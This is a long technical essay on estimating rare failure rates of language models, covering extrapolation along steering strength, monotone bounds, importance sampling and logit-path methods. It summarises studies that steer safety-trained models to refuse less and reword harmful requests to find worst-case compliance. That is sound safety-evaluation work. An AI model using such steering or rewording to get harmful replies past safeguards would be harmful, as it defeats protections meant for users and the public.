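Suppose an evaluator ran half of the prompts at α = 2 and the other half at α = 3, and nobody knows how the prompts were divided. Every prompt ran above the target of 0, so its observed outcome is an upper limit on its outcome at 0. The ceiling for the whole set is the average of those outcomes, 5.5 per cent. The 1 per cent observed at α = 2 can't be used as the ceiling, because the prompts run there might have been the easy ones. If the evaluator assigned prompts to settings at random, or ran every prompt at both, the 1 per cent would apply to all the prompts and become the ceiling. Evaluators can nearly always do one or the other, which economists rarely can.

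### Limits on slope and curvature

To get a lower bound on the rate at 0, the evaluator has to assume a limit on how fast the curve can fall. If the rate changes at most 20-fold per unit of α, it can fall at most 400-fold over two units, from 1 per cent to 0.0025 per cent. If it also changes at least 5-fold per unit, the rate at 0 is at most 0.04 per cent.

A limit on the slope of the rate itself narrows the possibilities much less. The rate rises by 9 percentage points between α = 2 and α = 3, so any limit that fits the data must allow a change of at least 9 points per unit. Over two units that allows a fall of 18 points. The rate can fall only 1 point before it reaches zero, so the limit does not rule out a fall to zero.

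Such limits depend on assumptions. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) sorts the assumptions that make extrapolation possible into three groups. The first group fixes the formula of the whole curve, as a straight line does. The second assumes that a property seen in the observed range, such as monotonicity or smoothness, continues outside it. The third relies on knowledge of the mechanism, such as a physical law.

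Their own proposal belongs to the second group. They assume that the slope outside the observed range stays between the shallowest and steepest slopes inside it. This gives an upper and a lower limit at every unmeasured setting. The limits are equal inside the observed range and usually move further apart with distance from it. The same method works with curvature in place of slope.

The assumption is stronger than it looks. If the log-rate is perfectly straight between α = 2 and α = 3, its slope there has only one value, so the upper and lower limits at α = 0 are both 0.01 per cent, even though nobody has gathered any evidence below α = 2. The assumption can also hold for the log-rate but fail for the rate itself. When the log-rate is straight, the rate climbs by 2.3 percentage points per unit of α at α = 2 and by 23 at α = 3. If the rate's slope never dropped below 2.3, the rate at α =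 0 would be at most −3.6 per cent, which is impossible.

An evaluator may be unwilling to limit the slope but willing to say which way the curve bends. If the log-rate is convex, its slope never decreases as α rises. The rate grows tenfold between α = 2 and α = 3, so it grows at most tenfold per unit below α = 2. It therefore falls at most a hundredfold from α = 2 to α = 0, where it is at least 0.01 per cent. If the log-rate is concave, its slope never increases as α rises, so the rate falls at least a hundredfold over the same range, to 0.01 per cent or less.

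There are reasons to expect either. When failures arise in two ways, the log-rate tends to be convex. Suppose 1 rollout in 2,000 fails for a reason that steering does not affect, and the rate of all other failures grows log-linearly. If the total failure rates at the measured settings are 1 and 10 per cent, the rate at α = 0 is 0.059 per cent, about six times what the straight line predicts. An error in this direction is dangerous because the line makes the model look safer than it is.

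A failure that requires several unlikely choices in a row can make the log-rate concave. If it requires two tokens, each with the same probability and with log-odds linear in α, the same totals imply a rate of 0.004 per cent at α = 0. A real failure may combine both patterns, so an evaluator who assumes that the log-rate curves in one direction needs to know something about how the failure happens.

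Okumura and Usui (2014), in *Concave-monotone treatment response and monotone treatment selection*, used concavity to estimate how much schooling raises pay. They assumed that each extra year adds no more than the one before, and that people who choose more schooling would on average earn at least as much as others with the same schooling. Their upper limits were substantially smaller than those from earlier, weaker sets of assumptions. But in the example here, the failure rate itself cannot be concave, because a concave curve through 1 and 10 per cent would have to be at or below −17 per cent at α = 0.

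### Two points and six straight lines

"The response is linear" is an incomplete statement unless it specifies the scale for each variable. Each row below describes a straight line on some pair of scales, and each line passes through 1 per cent at α = 2 and 10 per cent at α = 3.

| Vertical scale | Horizontal scale | Rate at α = 2.5 | Rate at α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | α | 5.5% | −17% |
| Log-rate | α | 3.2% | 0.01% |
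| Log-odds | α | 3.2% | 0.008% |
| Probit | α | 3.6% | 0.0005% |
| Log-rate | α² | 2.8% | 0.16% |
| Log-rate | log α | 3.6% | 0 |

A straight line through the rates rises by 9 points per unit of α, so at α = 0 it is 18 points below its value at α = 2, at −17 per cent. The log-rate line divides the rate by 10 twice over the same two units. The odds of failure are 1 to 9 at α = 3 and 1 to 99 at α = 2, so the log-odds line divides the odds by 11 for each unit, which gives 1 to 11,979 at α = 0. The probit line predicts a much lower rate because it follows the tail of a bell curve, as the log-probit curve in toxicology does, and that tail shrinks by a larger factor with each unit.

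The horizontal scale matters just as much. KL divergence grows roughly as α² close to the original model, so an evaluator who plots log-rates against it there is effectively using the fifth row, which predicts 16 times as many failures as the second. The last row is a power law, with the rate proportional to a power of α, so it always predicts zero at α = 0. Even without the impossible line and the power law, the predictions differ about 300-fold.

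Log-rate and log-odds lines give nearly the same prediction here because the two scales are almost identical when failures are rare. Their predictions differ more as rates approach 100 per cent. If the measured rates were 50 and 90 per cent, the log-odds line would predict 1.2 per cent at α = 0 and the log-rate line 15 per cent. On the logit path, log-odds are the natural scale for a single choice between two tokens, but no scale is sure to give a straight line for whole rollouts.

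A straight line also magnifies sampling error. The log-rate line's prediction at α = 0 is:

log r(0) = 3 × log r(2) − 2 × log r(3)

Here r is the failure rate. The straight-line prediction triples any error in the logarithm of the lower rate. If the evaluator saw 10 failures in 1,000 rollouts at α = 2 and 100 in 1,000 at α = 3, the 95 per cent interval for the prediction runs from about 0.0015 to 0.066 per cent, even if the line is exactly right. The same uncertainty raises the monotone ceiling only from 1 to about 1.8 per cent.

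### Why a good fit inside says little about outside

More measurements between α = 2 and α = 3 would help rule out some of these lines, but slowly. Even an evaluator who already knows the rates at both ends exactly would need about 20,000 rollouts at α = 2.5 to have an 80 per cent chance of telling the second row from the fifth.

The failure that steering does not affect is even harder to detect. With it, the rate at α = 2.5 is 3.12 per cent, compared with 3.16 per cent on the log-linear curve, and distinguishing the two would take about 1.7 million rollouts. At α = 1, the rates are 0.14 and 0.10 per cent, and about 53,000 rollouts would be enough. At α = 0, fewer than 10,000 would be enough. One measurement nearer the target can therefore be far more informative than many inside the observed range, and a direct test is better than any extrapolation when it is feasible.

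No amount of data inside the range can remove the problem entirely, because a curve that fits perfectly would still fit perfectly if it were changed only below α = 2. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) uses this fact to measure extrapolation uncertainty. The measure is the largest possible gap, at a distance δ outside the data, between two curves of an assumed type that agree everywhere inside it. For straight lines the gap is zero. For curves whose slope is at most L in either direction it is 2Lδ, because one curve can rise at slope L while the other falls at the same rate. For monotone curves it is infinite.

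That last result is consistent with the range of 0 to 1 per cent, because Shen and Meinshausen allow the response to be any number, while a failure rate cannot go below zero. On the log scale, where zero is infinitely far down, monotonicity leaves an infinite range for the failure rate too.

### Evidence in the scatter

Shen and Meinshausen found one situation where data inside the range do reveal the curve outside it. Most statistical models add random variation after the curve has done its work, as Y = g(X) + η, where X is the setting, g is the curve, η is the variation and Y is the response. Their method, engression, assumes instead that the variation comes first:

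Y = g(X + η)

In steering, η would be a prompt's offset from the typical prompt. Suppose every prompt follows the same curve, but each responds as if the evaluator had steered it by α + η instead of α. A prompt with η = −1, measured at α = 2, then shows what a typical prompt does at α = 1. Engression recovers this information because it fits the whole distribution of responses at each setting, not just the average. Under its assumptions, which include a strictly rising or falling curve, it finds the true curve as far beyond the measured settings as η extends. If η ranges from −1.5 to 1.5, measurements from α = 2 upwards would reveal the typical prompt's curve down to α = 0.5, but not at 0.

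In a test on air pollution, the researchers trained their models on the lowest quarter of one pollutant's values and predicted another pollutant at higher values of the first. Engression stayed accurate for some distance beyond the training data, then became less accurate. The same neural networks trained by ordinary regression gave wildly different predictions only a short distance beyond the training data.

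Stable predictions can still be wrong. The researchers also analysed a curved response measured at two settings, with the variation added after the curve is applied. Engression then produces a nearly straight line through the two averages. They call this a useful fallback, and it may be, but the straightness comes from the method and is not evidence about the response.

Evaluators would face two further obstacles. Steering moves some prompts the wrong way, which the theory cannot explain because a head start only shifts a prompt along the curve and cannot reverse its direction. The theory also needs a graded response, such as the gap between two logits, and a judge that only marks each rollout as a failure or a success does not provide one.

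### When a small dose does the opposite of a large one

The 1 per cent ceiling does not hold if mild steering makes failures rarer before stronger steering makes them more common. For example, the failure rate might be 2 per cent in the unaltered model, 1 per cent at α = 2 and 10 per cent at α = 3. Steering curves that peak and then fall also break monotonicity, but at high strength rather than low.

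Toxicologists call the low-dose version hormesis, meaning that a small dose has the opposite effect to a large one. Edward Calabrese, its best-known advocate, and his colleague Baldwin searched 20,285 articles from three journals. They found 668 dose-response curves suitable for testing and classed 245 of them, or 37 per cent, as hormetic.

Mushak (2009), in *Ad hoc and Fast Forward*, objected that only 74 of the 245 passed an ordinary test of statistical significance, or 11 per cent of all 668 curves. Calabrese (2009), in *Hormesis*, replied that the original researchers had run such tests on only 213 curves, which makes the rate 35 per cent. Mushak (2010), in *Hormesis*, answered that the right denominator depends on the question. Calabrese is right that an untested curve is not a negative result, so 11 per cent understates the rate among tested curves. But 35 per cent applies to the other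 455 curves only if they resemble the tested ones.

Neither figure shows how common hormesis is in general, whatever the denominator. Nine articles supplied more than half of the curves from one of the journals. Mushak also points out that a search through many curves will find some apparent reversals by chance unless the test becomes stricter. One of the other criteria required no significance test and accepted a curve if the response at three or more low doses differed from the untreated group's by at least 10%, in the right direction. Thayer, Melnick and colleagues (2005), in *Fundamental Flaws of Hormesis for Public Health Decisions*, note that a drop from 20 affected animals in 100 to 18 in 100 counts as such a difference.

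Calabrese also cites nearly 1,800 responses at doses below the apparent threshold for harm. Of these, 2.5 times as many were above the untreated group's response as were at or below it, whereas chance alone should give a roughly even split. Mushak replies that these doses came from curves already selected for the search. In US government toxicity tests, Calabrese and colleagues found signs of hormesis in 128 of 409 curves for body growth, but rated the evidence as low in 98 of those 128. These results make it plausible that hormesis occurs for some substances and effects, but they do not support treating it as the normal shape of a dose-response curve.

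Calabrese accepts that we should not expect hormesis where a disease is very rare without the chemical. A rate near zero cannot fall much. That would reassure an evaluator who knew that the unaltered model almost never fails, but the evaluator is still trying to find out whether that is true.

### Hormones and two effects at once

The case for reversals is stronger for chemicals that act on hormones. *Hormones and endocrine-disrupting chemicals* (2012), a review by Vandenberg and colleagues, collected hundreds of examples of non-monotone responses in cells, animals and people. It called them "remarkably common" for hormones and hormone-disrupting chemicals, and concluded that where they occur, one cannot predict the effects of low doses from the effects of high doses.

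The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) commissioned a stricter review. The reviewers gathered animal studies that had reported signs of non-monotone responses and analysed 179 sets of results, each with at least five dose groups. They applied six checks to each set, such as whether they could rule out chance variation around a monotone curve, or a single odd dose group, as the explanation for the reversal. Only 10 of the 179, or 6 per cent, passed all six checks, and another 36 passed five. In most of the rest, one odd dose group probably caused the apparent reversal.

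This 6 per cent comes from studies chosen because they had reported signs of a reversal, which pushes the figure up, so it is not the share of all chemicals with reversals. But most toxicology studies test so few doses that they could easily miss a real reversal.

EFSA's scientific committee then asked which reversals made biological sense. More, Benford and colleagues (2021), in *Opinion on the impact of non‐monotonic dose responses on EFSA′s human health*, found no clear signs of a reversal for bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics and the subject of many claims of reversals. They found a plausible reversal in testosterone levels after birth for the plasticiser DEHP, but not yet a demonstrated link to harm. A 2026 review, *Implications of Endocrine-Disrupting Chemicals for Human Health and Effective Methods for Prevention*, still describes the question as debated and best judged one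 compound at a time.

The most convincing cases of reversal have a known mechanism. Caffeine makes mice more active at low doses by blocking one type of receptor, and less active at very high doses through other effects. More and colleagues conclude that two processes can together produce a reversal even if each is monotone on its own.

Adding up different outcomes can do the same. In a study of the dioxin TCDD, tumours of the liver, lung, tongue and nose became more common, while those of the pituitary, uterus and several other organs became less common. No single type of tumour reversed direction, but Calabrese presented the total as hormetic. Thayer and colleagues reject that label, and also say the totals were unreliable because more of the high-dose animals died early.

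This can happen when an evaluator counts every kind of failure together. In the table, one kind halves with each unit of α and another grows 19.5-fold.

| α | First kind | Second kind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.001% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 9.75% | 10.0% |

The totals at α = 2 and 3 are again 1 and 10 per cent. The true rate at α = 0 is 2 per cent, which is twice the monotone ceiling and 200 times the log-rate line's prediction. The log-rate is still convex, so the floor of 0.01 per cent is still correct, though not very useful. With enough rollouts, an evaluator who counted the two kinds separately would see the first become rarer as α rises.

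### Every prompt, or prompts on average

Manski assumes that each person's response is monotone. An evaluator who runs the same prompts at every setting needs only the average response over those prompts to be monotone. This weaker assumption can hold even if steering moves the responses to many prompts in the wrong direction.

The weaker assumption protects only the mix of prompts to which it applies. Suppose a test set contains two equally common kinds of prompt:

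| α | Kind X | Kind Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 19.6% | 0.4% | 10% |

The average never falls in this table, and the true rate at α = 0 is below the 1 per cent ceiling, as it should be. If users instead send nine prompts of kind Y for every one of kind X, the rate at α = 2 is still 1 per cent, so an evaluator who corrects for the new mix gets the same ceiling. But the unaltered model then fails 1.44 per cent of the time, which is above that ceiling.

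If the rate had been monotone for each kind of prompt, the ceiling would have held for any mix once the evaluator corrected the measurement at α = 2. An evaluator can look for violations by plotting each kind of prompt separately. With a few thousand rollouts at each setting, the plots would show kind Y's fall from 1 to 0.4 per cent. They would not reveal a violation in a group the evaluator did not think to separate, or in one whose trend reverses only below α = 2.

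## When can samples from one setting be reweighted to describe another?

Bounds and fitted lines use only the failure rate at each setting. But a language model also assigns an exact probability to every text it could write, and an evaluator can use those probabilities to work out how often the unaltered model would have produced the failures that a steered model produced. This method, called importance sampling, needs no assumption about the shape of the response curve, but that doesn't guarantee it beats a fitted trend in practice.

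Let p(x) be the probability that the target model writes rollout x, and q(x) the probability that the sampled model, or proposal, writes it. Let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The target's failure rate r is the total probability of its failures:

r = Σ p(x) × h(x) = Σ q(x) × (p(x)/q(x)) × h(x)

The second form only multiplies and divides by q(x), but it is an average over the proposal's rollouts. An evaluator can therefore estimate it from n of them:

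r ≈ (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × h(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

A rollout's weight, w(x), is its probability under the unaltered model divided by its probability under the steered model. If the steered model writes a certain failing reply once in 100 attempts and the unaltered model writes it once in 100,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. To find the weight, the evaluator runs the rollout through both models and multiplies the ratios of their probabilities at every token. This requires running the target model in the circumstance of interest, so samples from a steered model can be reweighted to describe the unaltered one, but not to describe a circumstance that nobody can reproduce.

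### Two conditions on the weights

The proposal must be able to produce every failure that the target can. If q(x) is zero for some of these failures, the estimate omits them and is too low on average, however many samples the evaluator takes. Sampling from the full softmax distribution meets this condition, but a top-p cut-off on the proposal can violate it.

The other condition is that the weight must not be concentrated in a few samples. Suppose 1,000 samples contain 200 failures with an average weight of 0.001. The estimated failure rate is 200 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 0.0002. If one more of the samples were a failure with a weight of 10, the estimate would be 0.0102, about fifty times as high. A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, the squared sum of the failures' weights divided by the sum of their squares. It is 200 if the original 200 failures have equal weights, but drops to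 about 1 with the extra failure, which has about 98% of the failures' total weight.

Long rollouts make extreme weights likely. If the target's probability is 5 per cent higher than the proposal's at each of 200 tokens, the weight is about 17,000, and if it is 5 per cent lower, the weight is about 0.00004.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. If s is the share of the proposal's rollouts that fail, and D is the variance of the failures' weights divided by their squared mean, then:

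variance of the estimate / r² = (1/n) × ((1 − s)/s + D/s)

With 1,000 samples, s = 0.2 and equal weights, the standard error is 6 per cent of the rate. Direct sampling would need 1.25 million rollouts to match that precision at a rate of 0.0002. Stronger steering usually reduces the error by raising s, but it can also increase the error by raising D.

### How a batch can look precise and be wrong

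The evaluator has to estimate D from the same samples, which can be misleading. Suppose the target also has a second form of failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts, but steering towards the first form reduces this to once in 10 million. Each failure of the second form then has a weight of 10,000. The true failure rate is 0.0012, but only one batch in 10,000 will contain the second form. Nearly every other batch will show about 200 failures with similar weights and give a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.000175 to 0.000225. The estimate is then about a sixth of the true rate, and the evaluator cannot tell this from the weights.

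Importance sampling is still unbiased here, meaning that its average over endless batches is correct. The rare batch that contains the second form gives an absurd estimate of about 10, or 1,000 per cent, which offsets the low estimates from the other batches. Measured by variance, this proposal is more than 8,000 times less efficient than direct sampling.

Coverage is the share of the target model's failures whose form also occurs among the failures sampled elsewhere on the axis. In this example it is one sixth. Effective sample size can't reveal the gap, because it uses only the weights in the batch. Another check is whether the weights of all rollouts, failures included, average 1, but the missing form lowers that average by only 0.001, which is too little to notice.

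### Counting harmful replies

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to safety-trained models. They started with direct sampling, using 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark with no jailbreak (wording designed to defeat a model's safeguards). For each request, they took one greedy reply, which uses the most likely token at every step, and 10,000 randomly sampled replies. They used a judge model to identify the harmful replies.

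| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A single reply is poor evidence that a model will always refuse. But the right-hand column is sensitive to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63 per cent of requests, even if the model never complied. Olmo's figure was 17.9 per cent, so the judge's error rate on its replies must have been well below one in 10,000, but the rate could differ for other models. Importance sampling has the same problem because it estimates how often the judge would flag the target model's replies.

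To make harmful replies more common, the researchers steered each model's activations so that it refused less often. They then used two techniques to keep the proposal close to the target. The first is mixing, which averages the two models' probabilities at every token:

q_mix = (1 − a) × q + a × p

One way to limit the weights is to mix the two models' token probabilities. If the target model gives a token probability p and has a share a of the mixture, the mixed probability is at least a × p, so the ratio at each token is at most 1/a. Another way is to let the steered model write the first few tokens and the target model write the rest, which makes the ratio exactly 1 for every token after the switch. Combining the two, with a = 0.5 and a switch after five tokens, limits the weight of any reply to 2⁵, or 32. With mixing alone, the limit for a 200-token reply would be 2²⁰⁰, which is too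 large to be useful. Switching early helps only if the opening of a reply largely determines whether the model complies.

The researchers still had to choose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point. The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the target does. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so a single sample would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing the target's failures, so the researchers looked for the closest available one. They sampled replies under many random combinations of the three choices, weighted each harmful reply by how likely the target was to write it, and picked the combination that gave those weighted replies the highest average log-probability. This procedure, called the cross-entropy method, used a tenth of the requests, and the researchers then applied the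 chosen proposal to all of them. The choice could not account for forms of failure that none of the random combinations produced, and the estimate has the same limitation for failures missing from its own samples.

For most requests, estimates from 1,000 reweighted samples agreed with those from 10,000 direct ones. The researchers report that importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. In tests on sycophancy and hallucination, with 20 leading questions for each, importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. The advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was the rarer of the two.

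The comparison left out every request for which direct sampling found no harmful reply. These are the requests where an evaluator most needs the method, and they make up about four fifths of the total for Olmo. The direct estimates are also imprecise when harmful replies are rare. Ten harmful replies in 10,000 are compatible with any true rate from about 0.05 to 0.18 per cent.

Some of the estimates are far too low for direct sampling to confirm. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok 3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. For one request, Phi-4's estimated rate was 5 in a trillion for the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 for the worst rewording. They checked the high estimates by drawing 100 direct samples for each of 100 requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11 per cent of the original requests and to 61 per cent of the worst rewordings. This supports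 the high estimates for those rewordings, but not the estimate of 5 in a trillion.

Because wording matters so much, the rate for one request is a poor guide to deployment. The researchers therefore used the estimates for 30 per cent of the rewordings to predict the worst rate among the rest. If a share F of requests have a rate below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests has a rate above it is 1 − Fⁿ. The predictions were accurate, but the split was random, so rewordings of the same request could appear in both groups. Predicting the worst rate among new requests would be harder.

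### What happened when others tried it

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested this method against their own in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. In one test, a small story-writing model completed a prompt, and a classifier scored the result for toxicity. The true rate of toxic stories was about 1.2 in 100,000. The steered proposal produced them in 45 per cent of samples, but the weights were so uneven that the estimates were no more precise than those from direct sampling would have been. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, the estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000, whereas direct sampling with the same number of samples would have had one of about 2.9 in 100,000.

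Another test shows that poor coverage can make an estimate too low. Liu and colleagues set up the proposal for stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, and its estimate was within 3 per cent of the true rate. They then lowered the threshold to 3 and reused the same samples. The true rate was now 29 in 100,000, but the estimate was 12 in 100,000, 58 per cent too low. The proposal had concentrated on the most toxic stories and rarely produced the milder ones that now counted. An evaluator who widens the definition of a failure after sampling could underestimate the failure rate in the same way.

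A third test, on Llama 3.1 8B, is less informative. For two of the three kinds of harmful request, the steered proposal produced harmful replies less often than the original model did, and its estimates were 31 and 44 per cent too low. The proposal is meant to produce harmful replies more often, so these results mainly show that a good proposal can be hard to find.

Liu and colleagues' alternative samples from the original model rather than a separate proposal. It pauses at intervals, copies the unfinished texts that look most likely to end in a failure, and divides each text's weight among its copies. Because every token comes from the original model, the same samples remain valid when the definition of failure changes. With the threshold at 3, its estimates were off by 1 to 14 per cent.

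### Training a better proposal

Steering with one vector gives the evaluator few ways to adjust the proposal. Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the model to serve as the proposal, a method they call iterative unalignment. The training objective rewards movement towards the event and penalises distance from the original model. Training strengthens the penalty when the weights of recent samples become too uneven. The researchers state that this adjustment cannot guarantee coverage, because it responds only to failures that appear in the samples.

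The tests covered 319 events with known probabilities, using GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. In most of them, the event was that a particular token appeared within the next 10 to 50 tokens. Finding the true probability of such an event takes little compute, even when it is one in a billion. At each step of an ordinary rollout, the model gives a probability for the token, whether or not that token is sampled. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears, and averaging the sums over many rollouts, gives the event's probability even if the event never occurs in those rollouts.

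The researchers estimated the probabilities of 60 events on GPT-2, all between one in a billion and one in 10 million, using 128 samples per estimate. On average, 95 per cent of an event's estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. For events of 50 tokens with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, getting 95 per cent of estimates within a factor of ten took about 1,100 samples, compared with 92 million for direct sampling. When the researchers trained only a vector added to the activations, the gains over direct sampling shrank faster as the required accuracy rose.

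Training takes so much computation that the method is worthwhile only for very rare events. For one event with a probability of about 1 in 400, it took roughly 60 times as much computing time as direct sampling. Training was also unusually easy for the test events, because the probability of a token is an obvious quantity to reward. An evaluator interested in sabotage would need a measurable quantity that rises as the model gets closer to any form of sabotage. If the quantity didn't rise for one form, the proposal would probably underrepresent that form.

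### Tilting whole texts

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, reweight samples from a tilted version of the model. If φ(x) is a score for a whole text, such as how hard it is to read, the tilted probability is:

p_λ(x) = p(x) × exp(−λφ(x)) / Z(λ)

Here λ sets the strength of the tilt, a negative λ favours high scores, and Z(λ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Unlike amplification on the logit path, this formula tilts the probabilities of complete texts. No model can write from the tilted distribution directly, so the researchers use a Markov chain, a sequence of texts in which each depends only on the one before. At each step, they cut the current text at a random point, have the original model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result using a rule that favours the desired scores. A long enough chain visits texts in proportion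 to their tilted probabilities.

The researchers run chains at several strengths and pool the samples. p(x) cancels in the weights, leaving only the scores, the strengths and the unknown normalising constants Z. The researchers find the values of Z by solving a set of simultaneous equations. An evaluator could therefore use the method without seeing token probabilities.

Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a model trained on simple children's stories, to estimate how often it writes something very hard to read. They compared the result with 4.2 million directly sampled completions, which used about the same number of tokens. The chains reached scores far beyond any in the direct sample. Some of the texts scored as hardest to read just repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times.

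The researchers had only internal checks for estimates that they could not test by direct sampling. When they doubled the length of the chains, some estimates in the tail changed by nearly 100%. They conclude that these tail estimates are probably right to within an order of magnitude.

Yang and colleagues ran the chains on five of their events with known probabilities. The estimate was close for an event with a probability of 6 in 10,000 and about a third too low for one at 1 in 100,000. The chains never found the other three, the most common of which had a probability of about 2 in a million. The researchers were testing a rival to their own method and did not tune it for each event, so better settings might find rarer events. But they warn that standard convergence checks can pass even when a chain has missed the event entirely.

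### Estimating without ever seeing a failure

Every method so far needs at least one sampled failure to give an estimate above zero. Wu and Hilton (2024) also looked for a way around this in an early study of the problem, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They considered a different kind of rarity, estimating how often a model that always picks its most likely token would pick a given token on random input. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs for each of eight kinds of random text. Each method had the equivalent of about 65,000 runs to estimate probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

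Two of the four methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that favour the target token and reweighting them. The other two fitted a distribution to the model's internal numbers and used it to estimate the probability of a region they had never sampled. The simpler of these assumed that the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit follows a bell curve, and it did barely better than giving the same answer for every token.

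The more elaborate method split each activation into two parts, one along a chosen direction and one containing everything else. It assumed the two parts were independent, so any first part could be combined with any second part. This turns n real activations into n² artificial ones, or 65,000 into about 4 billion, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. This method did better than the bell curve but worse than importance sampling.

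Wu and Hilton remained interested in fitting activations because searching for a failure can be hopeless even when its probability is easy to work out. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but treating the output as random gives the probability of that hash. This approach requires an assumption about the unsampled region, much like assuming the shape of a response curve.

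Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that the split makes the two parts uncorrelated, which does not guarantee the independence the method assumes, and that the resulting estimates tend to be too high for rare events. Importance sampling over inputs has the opposite problem and often returns zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had dealt with zeros by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real evaluator would not have.

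Parulekar and Liu's own method moves through activation space in stages, each a little closer to the target, and multiplies the probabilities of passing from one to the next. Nine stages with a probability of one in ten each would give one in a billion. This method was usually more accurate than the n² method when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the n² method could do better because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator screening for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the n² method for that reason.

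## Can a trend measured where failures are common predict a rate too low to count?

Reweighting cannot count failures that never appear in the sample. An evaluator can instead fit a straight line to log-rates where failures are common and extend it, but the prediction is reliable only if the log-rate stays linear across settings that nobody has measured. Two methods from 2026 make this assumption on the logit path, and the results of both have been compared with direct counts.

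### A line between two versions of a model

Reichherzer and colleagues credit the earlier method, Logit Path Extrapolation, to Francisco Pernice and Santiago Aranguri, who introduced it in May 2026. It needs the model under evaluation and a less safe variant that complies with harmful requests far more often. AI developers usually have variants with less safety training. Every setting on the logit path lies between these two models, so the method extrapolates the failure rate but not the logits.

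Pernice and Aranguri number the settings from α = 0 for the less safe variant to α = 1 for the model under evaluation. For each harmful request, they start at α = 0.95 and move towards the less safe variant in steps of 0.05, drawing 10 rollouts at each setting, until at least half of the replies comply. They then move back towards α = 1, drawing up to 100 rollouts at each setting, and stop when a setting produces no compliant replies. They fit a line to the logarithms of the compliance rates below 50 per cent and extend it to α = 1.

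Suppose 100 rollouts at each of α = 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 give 40, 8 and 2 compliant replies. The fitted line falls about 4.5-fold per step and predicts 2.4 compliant replies per million at α = 1. If α = 0.70 had given 3 instead of 2, the prediction would have been 11 per million. One extra reply changes the prediction almost fivefold because the line extends six steps beyond data that span only two.

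The stopping rule also pushes the estimates up. If the true rate at a setting is 0.5 per cent, 100 rollouts contain no compliant reply about 61 per cent of the time, and that setting is then left out of the fit. When it is included, its measured rate is at least 1 per cent and on average about two and a half times the true rate. This makes the line too shallow at the end nearest the target.

Pernice and Aranguri tested Logit Path Extrapolation on Qwen 3 4B with 200 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing models. They drew 100,000 reference rollouts per request from the model and had GPT-5.4-mini judge whether each reply complied. They kept the requests that produced no compliant reply in 100 rollouts and divided them into those with at least one compliant reply in the 100,000 reference rollouts and those with none. The method distinguished the two groups as well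 as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many rollouts.

### Ranking prompts is easier than getting their rates right

This comparison uses AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher estimate to a random request from the group with compliant replies than to a random request from the other group, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Direct sampling scores badly here largely because it produces ties. If a model rarely complies with a request, a small batch will usually contain no compliant reply, so the request gets an estimate of zero, the same as a request the model always refuses. A fitted line gives almost every request its own number, which breaks the ties even if the numbers are inaccurate.

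AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would not change if every estimate were a thousand times too high. Compliance rates can also differ between requests by factors of hundreds or thousands, so a tenfold error often leaves the order unchanged. Suppose the true rates for two requests are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and the estimates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. The ranking is correct, but both estimates are ten times too high.

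A good ranking is enough for deciding which prompts to test next. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ranks prompts whose status is still unclear after a few rollouts, without first estimating each prompt's failure probability, so that evaluators can sample the most suspicious ones further. But a developer needs the rates themselves to know whether a million requests will produce one harmful reply or a thousand.

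### Choosing where to measure without a judge

Reichherzer and colleagues tested their method, Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), on failure rates. It follows a path from a fine-tuned model through the original model and beyond. In the Python example of comparing secret tokens, they first chose four settings by eye and fitted a line to the four failure rates. ALE instead uses an automatic scan to make the choice, and a single batch of 1,024 rollouts in place of the four rates.

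At each setting, the scan measures KL divergence from the original model, typically from 128 rollouts that nobody has to judge. To connect KL divergence with failures, suppose that amplification changes only how often the model fails, and not which failing or secure answers it writes. If P is the failure rate at a setting and q is the rate in the original model, then:

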